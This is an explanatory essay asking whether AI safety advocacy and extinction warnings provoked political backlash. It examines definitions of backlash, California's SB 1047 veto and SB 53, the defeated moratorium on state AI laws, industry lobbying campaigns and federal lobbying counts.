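# Does AI safety regulation provoke political backlash? The claim that "AI panic" backfired, and its evidence

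## What counts as a political backlash, and the events in dispute

AI safety regulation is the laws and official rules that governments use to try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or its developers might lose control of it. The subject moved into mainstream politics in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Safety advocates, the people and groups who press for such rules, have often based their case on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

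Some critics call these warnings "AI panic" because they consider them exaggerated, and say they backfired. In Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2024) argued that talk of doom led to extreme proposals, which then turned politicians, start-ups and academics against regulation. Other observers blame companies that wanted to avoid costs, or tactical mistakes by the advocates. Still others think the larger public reaction has been against AI itself. Most of them use the word "backlash", but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

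### Technical and political terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, unlike a program that only reads X-rays.

Legislators who want to regulate frontier models need a test for which models count, and many have chosen training compute. Training runs huge amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had earlier proposed a ban on open-source models (which anyone can download and modify) above 10^23, according to Weiss-Blatt. That threshold is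 a thousand times lower, and Meta's Llama 2 already exceeded it.

Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But it is crude, because smaller, specialised models may be equally dangerous or more so, as California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

In the United States, both the federal government and the fifty states make laws. A state's governor can sign or veto a bill that the state legislature has passed. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid the states to regulate a subject at all. Lawyers call this federal preemption. A moratorium on state AI laws is preemption for a fixed number of years.

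Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or hurt candidates, but may not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The midterms are the congressional elections halfway through a president's four-year term.

### The events

- **22 March 2023.** In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, governments should impose a moratorium.
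- **30 May 2023.** The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic put their names to a one-sentence statement. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced.
- **7 February 2024.** State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, a bill to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm.
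- **28–29 August 2024.** The California legislature gave SB 1047 its final approval.
- **29 September 2024.** Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- **1 July 2025.** The US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, Axios (2025) reported.
- **29 September 2025.** Newsom signed SB 53, California's first law on frontier models.
- **December 2025.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's first law on frontier models.
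- **September 2026.** Leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Donald Trump.
- **3 November 2026.** Americans voted in the midterms.

### Backlash and ordinary opposition

Backlash here means a strong adverse reaction that a proposal or campaign sets off, beyond the opposition that would have existed anyway. Nearly any rule that costs somebody money will meet opposition, so the word would add nothing if it covered all of it. Suppose fifty companies and trade groups write to a governor against a safety bill, and forty of them would have written against any bill that cost them as much, whatever its sponsors had said about extinction. Only the other ten letters are backlash. An observer sees all fifty letters and has to estimate how many would have been sent anyway.

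Political scientists define "backlash" in several ways, and much of the AI dispute depends on which definition is used. Eric Patashnik's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022) offers the broadest current definition, under which a backlash occurs when a policy change, or an attempted one, produces widely noticed resistance. Voters, protesters or organised elites may lead that resistance. Because the definition includes attempted changes, the campaign against SB 1047 counts as a backlash almost by default, even though the bill never became law.

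Karen Alter and Michael Zürn (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, use a much stricter definition. A movement counts only if it wants to return to an earlier social condition, its goals and tactics are extraordinary enough to challenge the accepted ways of doing politics, and it has entered mainstream public debate. Lobbying against a pending bill fits this definition poorly, because the tactics are routine and the opponents want to keep current law rather than restore an earlier condition. A federal ban on state AI laws fits better, at least where it would have disabled rules already in force. James Patterson (2023), in *Backlash to Climate Policy*, similarly defines climate backlash as an abrupt and forceful reaction by a significant number of actors who want to reverse a policy, often by means that break established norms.

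Patashnik later expanded the theory into a book, *Countermobilization*. In a review of it, Mallory SoRelle (2025) asked whether its broad definition of backlash includes ordinary politics. SoRelle doubts that "backlash" should describe interest groups that mobilise to avoid losing resources under a proposed policy, and suggests keeping the word for people who fear a loss of status. Under that narrower usage, a company that fights an AI safety bill because compliance would be expensive would not count, but a researcher who fights it because it seems to treat open scientific work as a public danger might.

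*Climate policy backlash* (2026), a systematic review, found that scholars variously explain backlash as reactionary behaviour, as interest groups defending themselves, as emancipatory action and as "ordinary" politics, and it cautions against forcing these into one concept. That advice is reasonable for describing a messy episode. But a claim that advocacy *caused* opposition needs a baseline, and only a definition that includes a counterfactual (what would have happened without the safety campaign, or without its alarming language) supplies one.

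The baseline rate of backlash to American regulation is probably high. Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that mention "backlash". The most appeared in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017, 2016 and 2019. In the 1960s the articles mostly concerned civil rights, but by the 2010s they had spread to health care, trade, immigration and many other issues. The count depends on what journalists chose to call backlash, and Patashnik offers it only as a rough indicator. Still, if resistance had become common across most fields of policy before anyone drafted a frontier-model bill, resistance to such a bill is weak evidence about how its supporters talked.

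In Patashnik's theory, as SoRelle summarises it, a sustained backlash needs a group with a motive (it would lose something substantial under the policy), the means to organise, and political openings. Patashnik's book includes cases with no backlash, such as the deregulation of air traffic control and the savings and loan bailout. Large AI companies facing a costly safety rule have the motive and the money, and the American system of government gives them many opportunities to block a law. The theory would therefore predict organised opposition to the rule even if nobody had mentioned the risk of extinction.

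### Where a backlash could appear

Countermobilisation is organised action by companies, investors, trade associations, universities or professional groups against a policy they expect to harm them. It appears in lobbying records, open letters and super PAC spending. It counts as backlash if it exceeds the baseline, and as ordinary opposition otherwise.

Legislators and executives also react, through votes, vetoes and executive orders. These are easy to date and count but harder to interpret, since a senator may vote no out of conviction, under pressure from donors, or for fear of voters. Patashnik notes that the threat of a backlash can be enough to make policymakers timid. Some of the reaction may therefore leave no record, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced.

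In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015), Benjamin Bishin, Thomas Hayes and colleagues defined backlash among voters as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo. They tested for backlash over gay rights by randomly assigning people to read an invented news story about a court legalising gay rights in Oregon, the state legislature doing so, a gay pride parade or, for the control group, gun control. They then measured warmth toward gay men and lesbians and support for same-sex marriage. Within days of two real, widely reported Supreme Court rulings in favour of gay rights in June 2013, they also gave the control version to a new sample. They found no backlash, even in the groups most likely to show it.

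Yet newspapers had been reporting an anti-gay backlash for years. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, offered an explanation based on Iowa, where voters removed three judges in 2010 after a ruling that legalised same-sex marriage. Using campaign contributions and voting patterns, they argued that organised opponents had mobilised people who already agreed with them, without a broad change in opinion. They concede that it is hard to find a decisive test between the two accounts, and they cite other research in which support for gay rights did fall after court decisions. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI, because opinions are hard to shift once people have formed them, and in 2023 many people had barely begun to form one about AI law. But with AI too, a loud campaign by organised opponents can look, in the press, like a loss of public support.

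The last place a backlash can appear is in policy itself, as repeal, dilution or preemption. Backlash in the other places does not necessarily lead to backlash in policy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium on state AI laws was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta and had the support of White House technology advisers, but only one senator voted to keep it.

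A headline about an "AI backlash" may refer to a backlash against AI or against its regulation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) uses the phrase to mean the public turning against AI and demanding more rules, and cites a survey in which 72% of American adults had concerns about the technology. That reaction would help safety advocates.

### Four claims in one phrase

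"AI panic backfired" can mean at least four things. In rising order of strength:

1. Safety proposals met opposition.
2. Opposition grew beyond what would have existed anyway.
3. Alarming language caused the growth, as opposed to the rules' costs or content.
4. The net result was weaker safety policy than if advocates had said less.

Newsom's veto is enough to establish claim 1. But that claim is compatible with every rival explanation, so it cannot support the other three claims.

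Testing Claim 2 requires a comparison with how the same companies and politicians treated AI bills of similar cost that were unrelated to catastrophe, or how they treated safety bills before alarm about AI became prominent.

Claim 3 requires a narrower comparison, with a case in which calmer advocates propose the same rules. The veto message makes this comparison awkward because Newsom objected to the content of SB 1047. He argued that the bill singled out models by size and cost, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system. He agreed with the bill's author about the danger, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. However, a governor's published reasons may not be the real ones, and alarm could have done its damage earlier by encouraging advocates to write a stricter bill. Weiss-Blatt seems to have something like this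 in mind. According to the article, politicians come to regret listening to the warnings because the ideology is extreme, the bills are vague, and the bills ignore trade-offs. Only the first reason concerns alarm as such, since a calm advocate could also draft a vague bill that ignores trade-offs.

Claim 4 concerns results, and it can fail even if the other three hold. A campaign might provoke opponents who would otherwise have stayed quiet and still lead to more safety law than there would have been without it. California had no frontier-model law when the two open letters appeared in 2023, but it had one by the end of September 2025, a year after the veto. Someone who defends claim 4 has to argue that quieter advocacy would have produced a stronger or earlier law in California, or that losses elsewhere outweigh the state's gains.

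## The case that alarm about AI backfired

Weiss-Blatt argues that frightening predictions win attention, that the attention helps the people who made them press for strict rules, and that the politicians who listen come to regret it. Her Techdirt article appeared on 30 December 2024, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and consists mostly of examples.

For the first step, she pairs alarming statements with the access to lawmakers they seem to have brought. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said there would soon be no humans left, and then addressed members of Congress. Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture doubted that humanity would survive the decade, and later spoke to the House of Lords about extinction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety put the probability of doom at 80% and later worked with Senator Wiener on SB 1047.

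The evidence for the second step is a set of proposals from advocacy groups and consultants. The Center for AI Policy wanted strict licensing, curbs on open-source models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. The "Narrow Path" plan called for a 20-year pause, compared with six months in the 2023 open letter. Gladstone AI, which wrote its report under a $250,000 federal contract, raised the possibility of jail for people who release powerful models.

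Weiss-Blatt cites evidence of regret from Europe, California and Washington. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the European Union's AI Act, said its reach had ended up too broad. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, complained that regulation especially burdens young technology companies. In California, a coalition formed against SB 1047, and the governor vetoed the bill. In Washington, a bipartisan House task force saw little evidence for restricting open models, and the incoming Trump administration seemed less inclined to heed warnings of doom.

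The examples suggest why rules driven by alarm might provoke more opposition than other costly rules, though Weiss-Blatt doesn't spell it out. If the alternative is extinction, almost any cost looks small, so whoever drafts the rule has little reason to ask who will bear it. The rule then affects many people besides the large companies that would have fought it anyway. According to Weiss-Blatt, SB 1047 caught academics and start-up founders off guard. Opposition from a professor who has never lobbied before is more plausibly backlash than opposition from a trade association that lobbies every year.

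People who propose limits on AI can also lose credibility when models exceed those limits and nothing terrible happens. Weiss-Blatt quotes the venture capitalist Krishnan Rohit, who remarked that the danger line is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". She overstates this in one respect when she writes that all the proposed bans came with a claim that crossing the threshold would bring doom. Gladstone, in the passage she quotes, treated powerful models as dangerous until somebody proved them safe. A year without disaster doesn't refute that position, because it concerns the burden of proof.

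### The tech panic cycle

The belief that panics about technology fade on their own is older than the dispute over AI. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, wrote in 2013 about "technopanics", intense public, political and academic responses to new media or technologies. On 1 May 2023, between the two open letters, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. The paper applied a four-stage version of the idea to AI and advised governments to put new rules for generative AI on hold.

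In their first stage, Trusting Beginnings, few people know the technology and fear is low, until alarmists notice it. During Rising Panic, politicians repeat the fears, threatened industries join in, and journalists compete for the most outrageous claim. Deflating Fears begins when the public adopts the technology and sees its benefits, and ends at the "point of practicality", when people stop believing the alarmists. In the last stage, Moving On, the alarmists find a newer technology to worry about.

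Grady and Castro draw their cases from printed books, recorded sound and film. In the 1920s, for example, newspapers blamed jazz for delinquency, suicide and murder. It is fair to point out such mistakes, but the list includes only fears that proved empty. Some alarms about useful products were correct, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, and people in the middle of an alarm cannot use the cycle to tell which kind it is.

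The cycle also describes how fear fades, while Weiss-Blatt's claim needs an explanation of backlash. In Grady and Castro's account, people get used to the technology, which doesn't require anyone to organise against the alarmists or any politician to regret anything. Weiss-Blatt joins the two ideas in one sentence of the Techdirt article, writing that AI panic "reached the point of practicality and began to backfire".

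The closest thing to a backlash in Grady and Castro's history came in 1942, when the American Federation of Musicians banned its members from making records because it feared for their jobs. In a poll, 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the union. Despite this opposition, the union agreed to wind down the ban only in return for royalties.

### Measuring alarm in the press

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a primer for the Abundance Institute, argued that existential risk gets most of the attention while other risks are played down. It listed signs of a technopanic, such as religious language, allusions to *The Terminator* and silence about trade-offs. It then quoted extreme passages under eight headings, including some from Tegmark and the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Peggy Noonan. These passages prove that alarming articles appeared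 in prominent places, but the primer did not count articles, so it can't show what share of the coverage was alarming.

Their readership figures are more useful. Ian Hogarth's column on "God-like AI" was the most-read story in the *Financial Times* on the day it appeared. Steve Rose, an editor at the *Guardian*, said that AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case ones. These two anecdotes are thin evidence, but they support the first step of the argument, that alarm attracts attention.

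The primer also uses polls to show how alarm affected the public. In the two it calls perhaps the most insightful, both by Monmouth University, the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. The panic the primer describes can't have caused that rise, because Monmouth published the second survey on 15 February 2023. The *New York Times* story about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the primer describes as the turning point in coverage, appeared a day later, and the first open letter came weeks after that.

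Their count of bills has a different weakness. They report more than 90 AI-related bills by midsummer 2023 and nearly 600 in the states by April 2024, but the two totals come from different trackers. Both also cover AI bills of every kind, so a surge of interest in deepfakes or hiring software would raise them as much as fear of extinction would.

Researchers who measured news coverage found less alarm than these examples suggest. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that dystopian depictions of AI had far outweighed utopian ones. But *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classed 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading US dailies took a cautious tone and wrote more about current uses than speculative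 futures. According to Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, earlier research described the coverage as generally positive and led by industry. In a 2018 British study, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements.

These counts don't settle what happened in the spring of 2023. The British study predates it by years, and the headline analysis begins more than a year after it. A headline can also be gloomy about AI without mentioning extinction. And a few frightening headlines may have more influence than their number suggests, an assumption made in an analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines that Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) describes.

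Researchers at the University of Zurich have tested one part of the technopanic argument, the primer's concern that scare tactics crowd out sober discussion of other problems. In their experiment with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, those who saw apocalyptic warnings remained highly alert to bias, misinformation and job losses, as SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reported. Crowding out could still happen in a newsroom or a legislative committee, where time is short.

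### What the exhibits can support

Of the four claims packed into "AI panic backfired", Weiss-Blatt's exhibits comfortably support only claim 1.

| Exhibit | Kind of evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals for bans, licences and jail | Quotations | None; they show strict ideas, and no reaction to them |
| $1.6 billion for hundreds of safety groups | Count | None directly |
| EU AI Act | Quotations from after the deal on the law | Claim 1: safety proposals met opposition |
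| SB 1047 | Sequence of events | Claim 1, with a hint of claim 2: more opposition than usual |
| Change of mood in Washington | Sequence of events and quotations | Claim 1 |

The $1.6 billion is Weiss-Blatt's estimate of what effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of AI safety work, has put into the field. It includes $665 million from a single cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute and about $780 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The money pays for research and recruitment as well as politics. It gave advocates the means to campaign, but the funding itself may also have provoked people. At the end of 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote that the campaign might backfire as more came out about this "influence operation". That backlash would be a reaction to the donors, and a calm campaign with the same donors would have faced it too.

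None of the European critics in the article mentions extinction. Mazzini and Draghi object to breadth, legal uncertainty and the burden on young firms. The article also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on why the company could not yet offer its video generator Sora in Europe. In an endnote, Weiss-Blatt guesses that he meant a mixture of the AI Act and earlier EU laws on privacy and digital markets. Fear of AI catastrophe did not motivate those earlier laws.

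SB 1047 is better evidence, because the opposition included people who don't usually fight regulation. But the bill was milder than most of the proposals on Weiss-Blatt's list. Its compute threshold was ten times higher than the one the Future of Life Institute had suggested, and it didn't include a pause. So the argument also depends on extreme proposals having turned people against a more moderate one, which researchers on social movements call a negative radical flank effect. Weiss-Blatt doesn't show that the bill's opponents had the extreme proposals in mind.

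In Washington, a presidential election had just changed the administration, and the article gives no reason to think that warnings of AI doom had much to do with that.

Claims 2 and 3 need a comparison case, which Weiss-Blatt's article never provides. The primer contains two candidates. Italy banned ChatGPT for a month in 2023 over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley cited privacy, children and foreign adversaries when he proposed federal licensing of generative AI. Politicians can evidently arrive at strict measures without apocalyptic arguments, but the article doesn't compare the resistance to such measures with the resistance to SB 1047.

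Weiss-Blatt deserves some credit for foresight. *Publications*, her list of press quotations, records that she told *Scientific American* that effective altruism's reputation was deteriorating and that a backlash was coming. The same list shows that she also took a side in the fight she predicted, describing SB 1047 to *Ars Technica* as legislation led by fiction.

### Did fear fail, or work too well?

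On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

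Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark said the company agreed with the administration in many areas and expressed its disagreements in a "substantive, fact-forward way". Anthropic had backed SB 53, California's transparency law, only because Congress had not acted. Clark argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, would help the whole industry.

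Sacks offered no evidence in the quoted remarks that Anthropic drove the states' legislation. By the primer's count, nearly 600 state bills were pending or introduced a year and a half earlier, well before Anthropic backed SB 53. Clark's reply also leaves out that a company can state its case factually and still gain from rules it can afford more easily than its rivals can.

If fear did produce a frenzy of state regulation, it worked, at least for people who wanted that regulation. Weiss-Blatt had put her name to a version of this criticism seven months before the backlash article. Her complaint in the primer was that alarm leads politicians to adopt harsh rules. In its example, alarm succeeded, because fear of nuclear weapons helped to hold back nuclear power for decades. Clark drew the opposite lesson from the same history and wanted modest rules early, to avoid the "reactive, restrictive"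 regulation that the nuclear industry got.

The two criticisms can both hold if they describe different stages. Fear might produce state bills, and the bills might then provoke a reaction from governors and in Washington, where Sacks worked. Both can also hold if "backfire" means that lawmakers regret a law, which is how Weiss-Blatt uses the word for Europe. Safety advocates lost only in California, which blocked SB 1047. The EU adopted its AI Act, so the people who wanted a strict law there got one. Weiss-Blatt nonetheless presents both as the same kind of cautionary tale.

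Sacks's charge that the warnings caused a burst of state regulation also makes it harder to defend claim 4, that alarm left safety policy weaker than silence would have.

### How the charge changed after 2024

Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reviewed a documentary that gives several prominent pessimists a large role. She complained that the film absorbs the panic and makes its loudest voices respectable to a mainstream audience. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the panic peaked and fell in 2024. A few months earlier, in December 2025, Weiss-Blatt had written about a co-founder of the group Stop AI, whose alleged threats led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices. The harm described in that article is the radicalisation of vulnerable people, and the article hardly discusses regulation.

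Her newsletter's emphasis has clearly shifted. In spring 2026, according to Reletter's index of *AI PANIC*, she reported on a study under a headline saying that doomsday warnings neither concern nor mobilise the public. The opening lines describe years of extinction narratives that "failed to resonate". A message that fails to move people is different from one that provokes them, and the primer had used polls to show how far the fear had spread. Both findings can be true if people accept the risk when polled but do nothing about it.

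The AI researcher Andrew Ng picked up the same study from Weiss-Blatt's newsletter. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) agreed that the extinction message had largely failed, but said this was because "our community beat it back". His explanation credits organised opponents, whereas Weiss-Blatt had argued that the alarm defeated itself. Ng also warned that messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children worked better, and that campaigners had taken them to the states after failing in Washington. Some safety groups had broadened their material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects, and that videos with such backing often left out the direst forecasts.

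The direst forecasts returned when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cited the data scientist David Shor's figure that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Also in September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of the most powerful systems, and Krieger reported in *AI* that AI-linked shares fell in response.

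Fortune (2026) took the reaction to Coxon, including from Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, as a sign that politicians could now talk about extinction without embarrassment. The tech panic cycle doesn't explain this, because it predicts that familiarity would have calmed people down after nearly four years of ChatGPT. Fortune argued that Geoffrey Hinton's warning in May 2023 had to persuade people on its own merits because there was no wider public anger at AI then, as there was by 2026. If that is right, the effect of a warning depends heavily on what else people hold against AI at the time, and the reception that safety advocates got in 2024 is a poor guide to how people will respond to the same warnings in another year.

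## The case that affected companies organised the opposition

Supporters of SB 1047 say that companies and their investors organised against the bill in 2024 because it threatened the companies with costs and lawsuits. They don't mention anyone's tone. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely made this argument most fully in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), while the bill was still before the legislature. Lovely pointed out that the heads of the leading AI companies had warned of extinction and asked for regulation, yet none of those companies supported the bill. After the veto, Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) focused mostly on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. SB 1047 relied on liability to enforce its rules, and the industry didn't want to be liable.

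The bill's sponsors said much the same. "Liability is alien to tech," said Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety went further, saying that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. If Hendrycks was right, investors would have opposed the bill even if its sponsors had been calmer, so their opposition wasn't backlash.

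Two comparisons support him. Wiener recalled that many people in technology had opposed California's 2018 privacy law and predicted that everyone would leave the state. And in August 2024, while SB 1047 was nearing its final votes, a bill to tax large platforms and fund local journalism was dropped in favour of a deal for voluntary contributions, which The American Prospect reported Google had orchestrated. Neither bill concerned extinction, so the baseline level of opposition was high, at least among large companies. But The Markup reported that, of the dozens of AI bills in California that year, none drew more disdain from big companies, founders and investors than SB 1047. The bill seems to have drawn opposition beyond that baseline, though it also threatened developers with heavier liability, which might explain the difference.

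### The campaign

Trade associations did much of the early work of opposing SB 1047. TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, opposed the bill, and Google and Meta also wrote to lawmakers in their own names. In late August the associations asked the governor to veto it. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists eight signatories, including the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) granted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but objected that it still "regulates model development instead of misuse". Two more associations requested a veto on 30 August in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), on behalf of thousands of companies. All of these letters are public and document the opposition directly.

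Lovely considered the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) the most coordinated and intense opponent. Its founders and partners published open letters and newspaper articles, which Lovely thought described the bill inaccurately. The firm also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Both firms presented themselves as defenders of "little tech", and both had invested in OpenAI.

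A poll from the California Chamber of Commerce found that 46% of likely voters opposed the bill and 28% supported it. Before answering, respondents read that the law could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although the bill covered only models above its $100 million threshold. The poll is therefore better evidence of the campaign's message than of public opinion in California. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked a milder question that month and found 70% support.

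Company influence is harder to establish among the bill's academic opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whom the press often calls the "godmother of AI", wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source developers. Academics in the University of California system made the same claim in an open letter. Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's billion-dollar start-up, which *Fortune* did not disclose. The investment and the omission are on record, but it is an inference that the investment shaped Li's opinion or that the firm had any hand in the article.

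On 15 August eight Democrats in Congress, all from California, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised the letter, and Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna also signed it. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill the next day, calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Lovely examined the top 20 career contributors of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. AI companies, AI investors and software firms in trade groups that opposed the bill had given $4.2 million, nearly half of those contributors' total, including almost $1 million from Google. These figures include gifts from employees. Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

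These sums are documented, but it has not been established that they bought the letters. Employees of large companies tend to donate to whoever represents the district, and a member for Silicon Valley might defend its companies without any donations. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) also explained their position in a second letter, to the speaker of the state assembly. They argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a restrictive law, that developers would stop releasing open models, and that the subject belonged to the federal government. They supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster. They wrote that their staff constantly talked to companies and venture capitalists, but also to academics and civil society. Lovely noticed that the earlier letter used many of the same arguments as industry lobbyists, but neither this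 overlap nor the contact with industry shows who persuaded whom.

Pelosi was rumoured to want to deny Wiener a victory because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. She denied this in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, saying her position had "nothing to do with elections".

The last stage was the governor's office. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom, and Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to Newsom. The investor Ron Conway, a donor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) also named Conway as an opponent of the bill, and added that he had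 supported both Newsom and Wiener.

No public evidence shows what any of them said to Newsom or whether it changed his mind. He had hinted at his doubts in May, before the investors' open letters, when he told an AI symposium that California could end up in "a perilous position" if it overregulated. In the same speech, he said the state had an obligation to lead. The campaign may have persuaded an undecided governor, or he may already have agreed with it.

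### How the AI companies divided

Google and Meta opposed the bill openly, and OpenAI joined them in August, saying that the federal government should handle serious AI risks as a matter of national security. Microsoft told Lovely that it was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, endorsed the bill on 26 August and described the decision as "a tough call".

Anthropic changed its position the most. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was too early for such regulation. In July the company offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, mainly so that the state would penalise developers after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions in advance. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but stopped just short of endorsing it. Anthropic remained a member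 of TechNet, so an association's letter doesn't reliably show what each of its members wanted.

Some critics suspected the largest developers of regulatory capture, believing the bill would protect them and harm small firms. The split over the bill makes a simple version of this charge hard to believe, because three of the richest companies in the field fought it. The bill's cost threshold also exempted nearly all small firms.

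Lofgren and Eshoo had a subtler version of this argument that the split doesn't refute. They said that if only a few large firms must comply, those firms will have the most influence over how the state interprets the rules. Small companies that build on free models could also suffer if Meta stopped releasing them. A law can strengthen incumbents that don't want it, for example by hurting their competitors more.

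The split is also evidence against the view that financial interest explains everything. Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which Conway had invested in, sold similar products and faced similar duties under the bill, yet they ended up on different sides.

### What lobbying disclosures can show

Federal law requires lobbyists to report their clients and the subjects they raise. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported that 158 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, later counted 458 for 2023 and 648 for 2024, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reported that OpenSecrets counted 774 for 2025. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy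 group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted individual lobbyists instead of organisations and used a wider definition of AI lobbying that includes data centres and self-driving vehicles.

| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI | Lobbyists working on AI issues |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 |
| 2023 | 451–458 | 2,210 |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 |
| 2025 | 774 | 3,570 |

A full count for 2026 won't be possible until the year is over. In *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, Cama (2026) found that for data centres alone, more than 200 organisations lobbied between April and June, compared with fewer than 100 a year earlier.

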